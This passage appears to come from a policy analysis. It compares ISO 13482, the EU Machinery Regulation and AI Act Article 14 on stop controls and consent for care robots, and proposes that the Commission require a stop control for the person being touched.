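| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a replacement at the approval stage in June 2026 | Covers emergency and protective stops | Covers mental stress | No separate heading in the 2024 draft's general requirements |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Required, with some exceptions for emergency stops | Must be minimised for operators; autonomous machines must respond to people "adequately" | Not mentioned |
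| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 for high-risk medical devices; matching rules for machinery due by then | Required for the overseer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three are about how manufacturers design robots. A care home can still be liable under the law on consent and restraint if it lets a robot that complies with them keep washing someone who has refused. But a carer can't stop a robot in time if its maker never built in a way to detect a refusal. The Commission could address this when it writes the new machinery requirements, by requiring a stop control for the person the robot is touching and requiring that person to consent again before the robot resumes.
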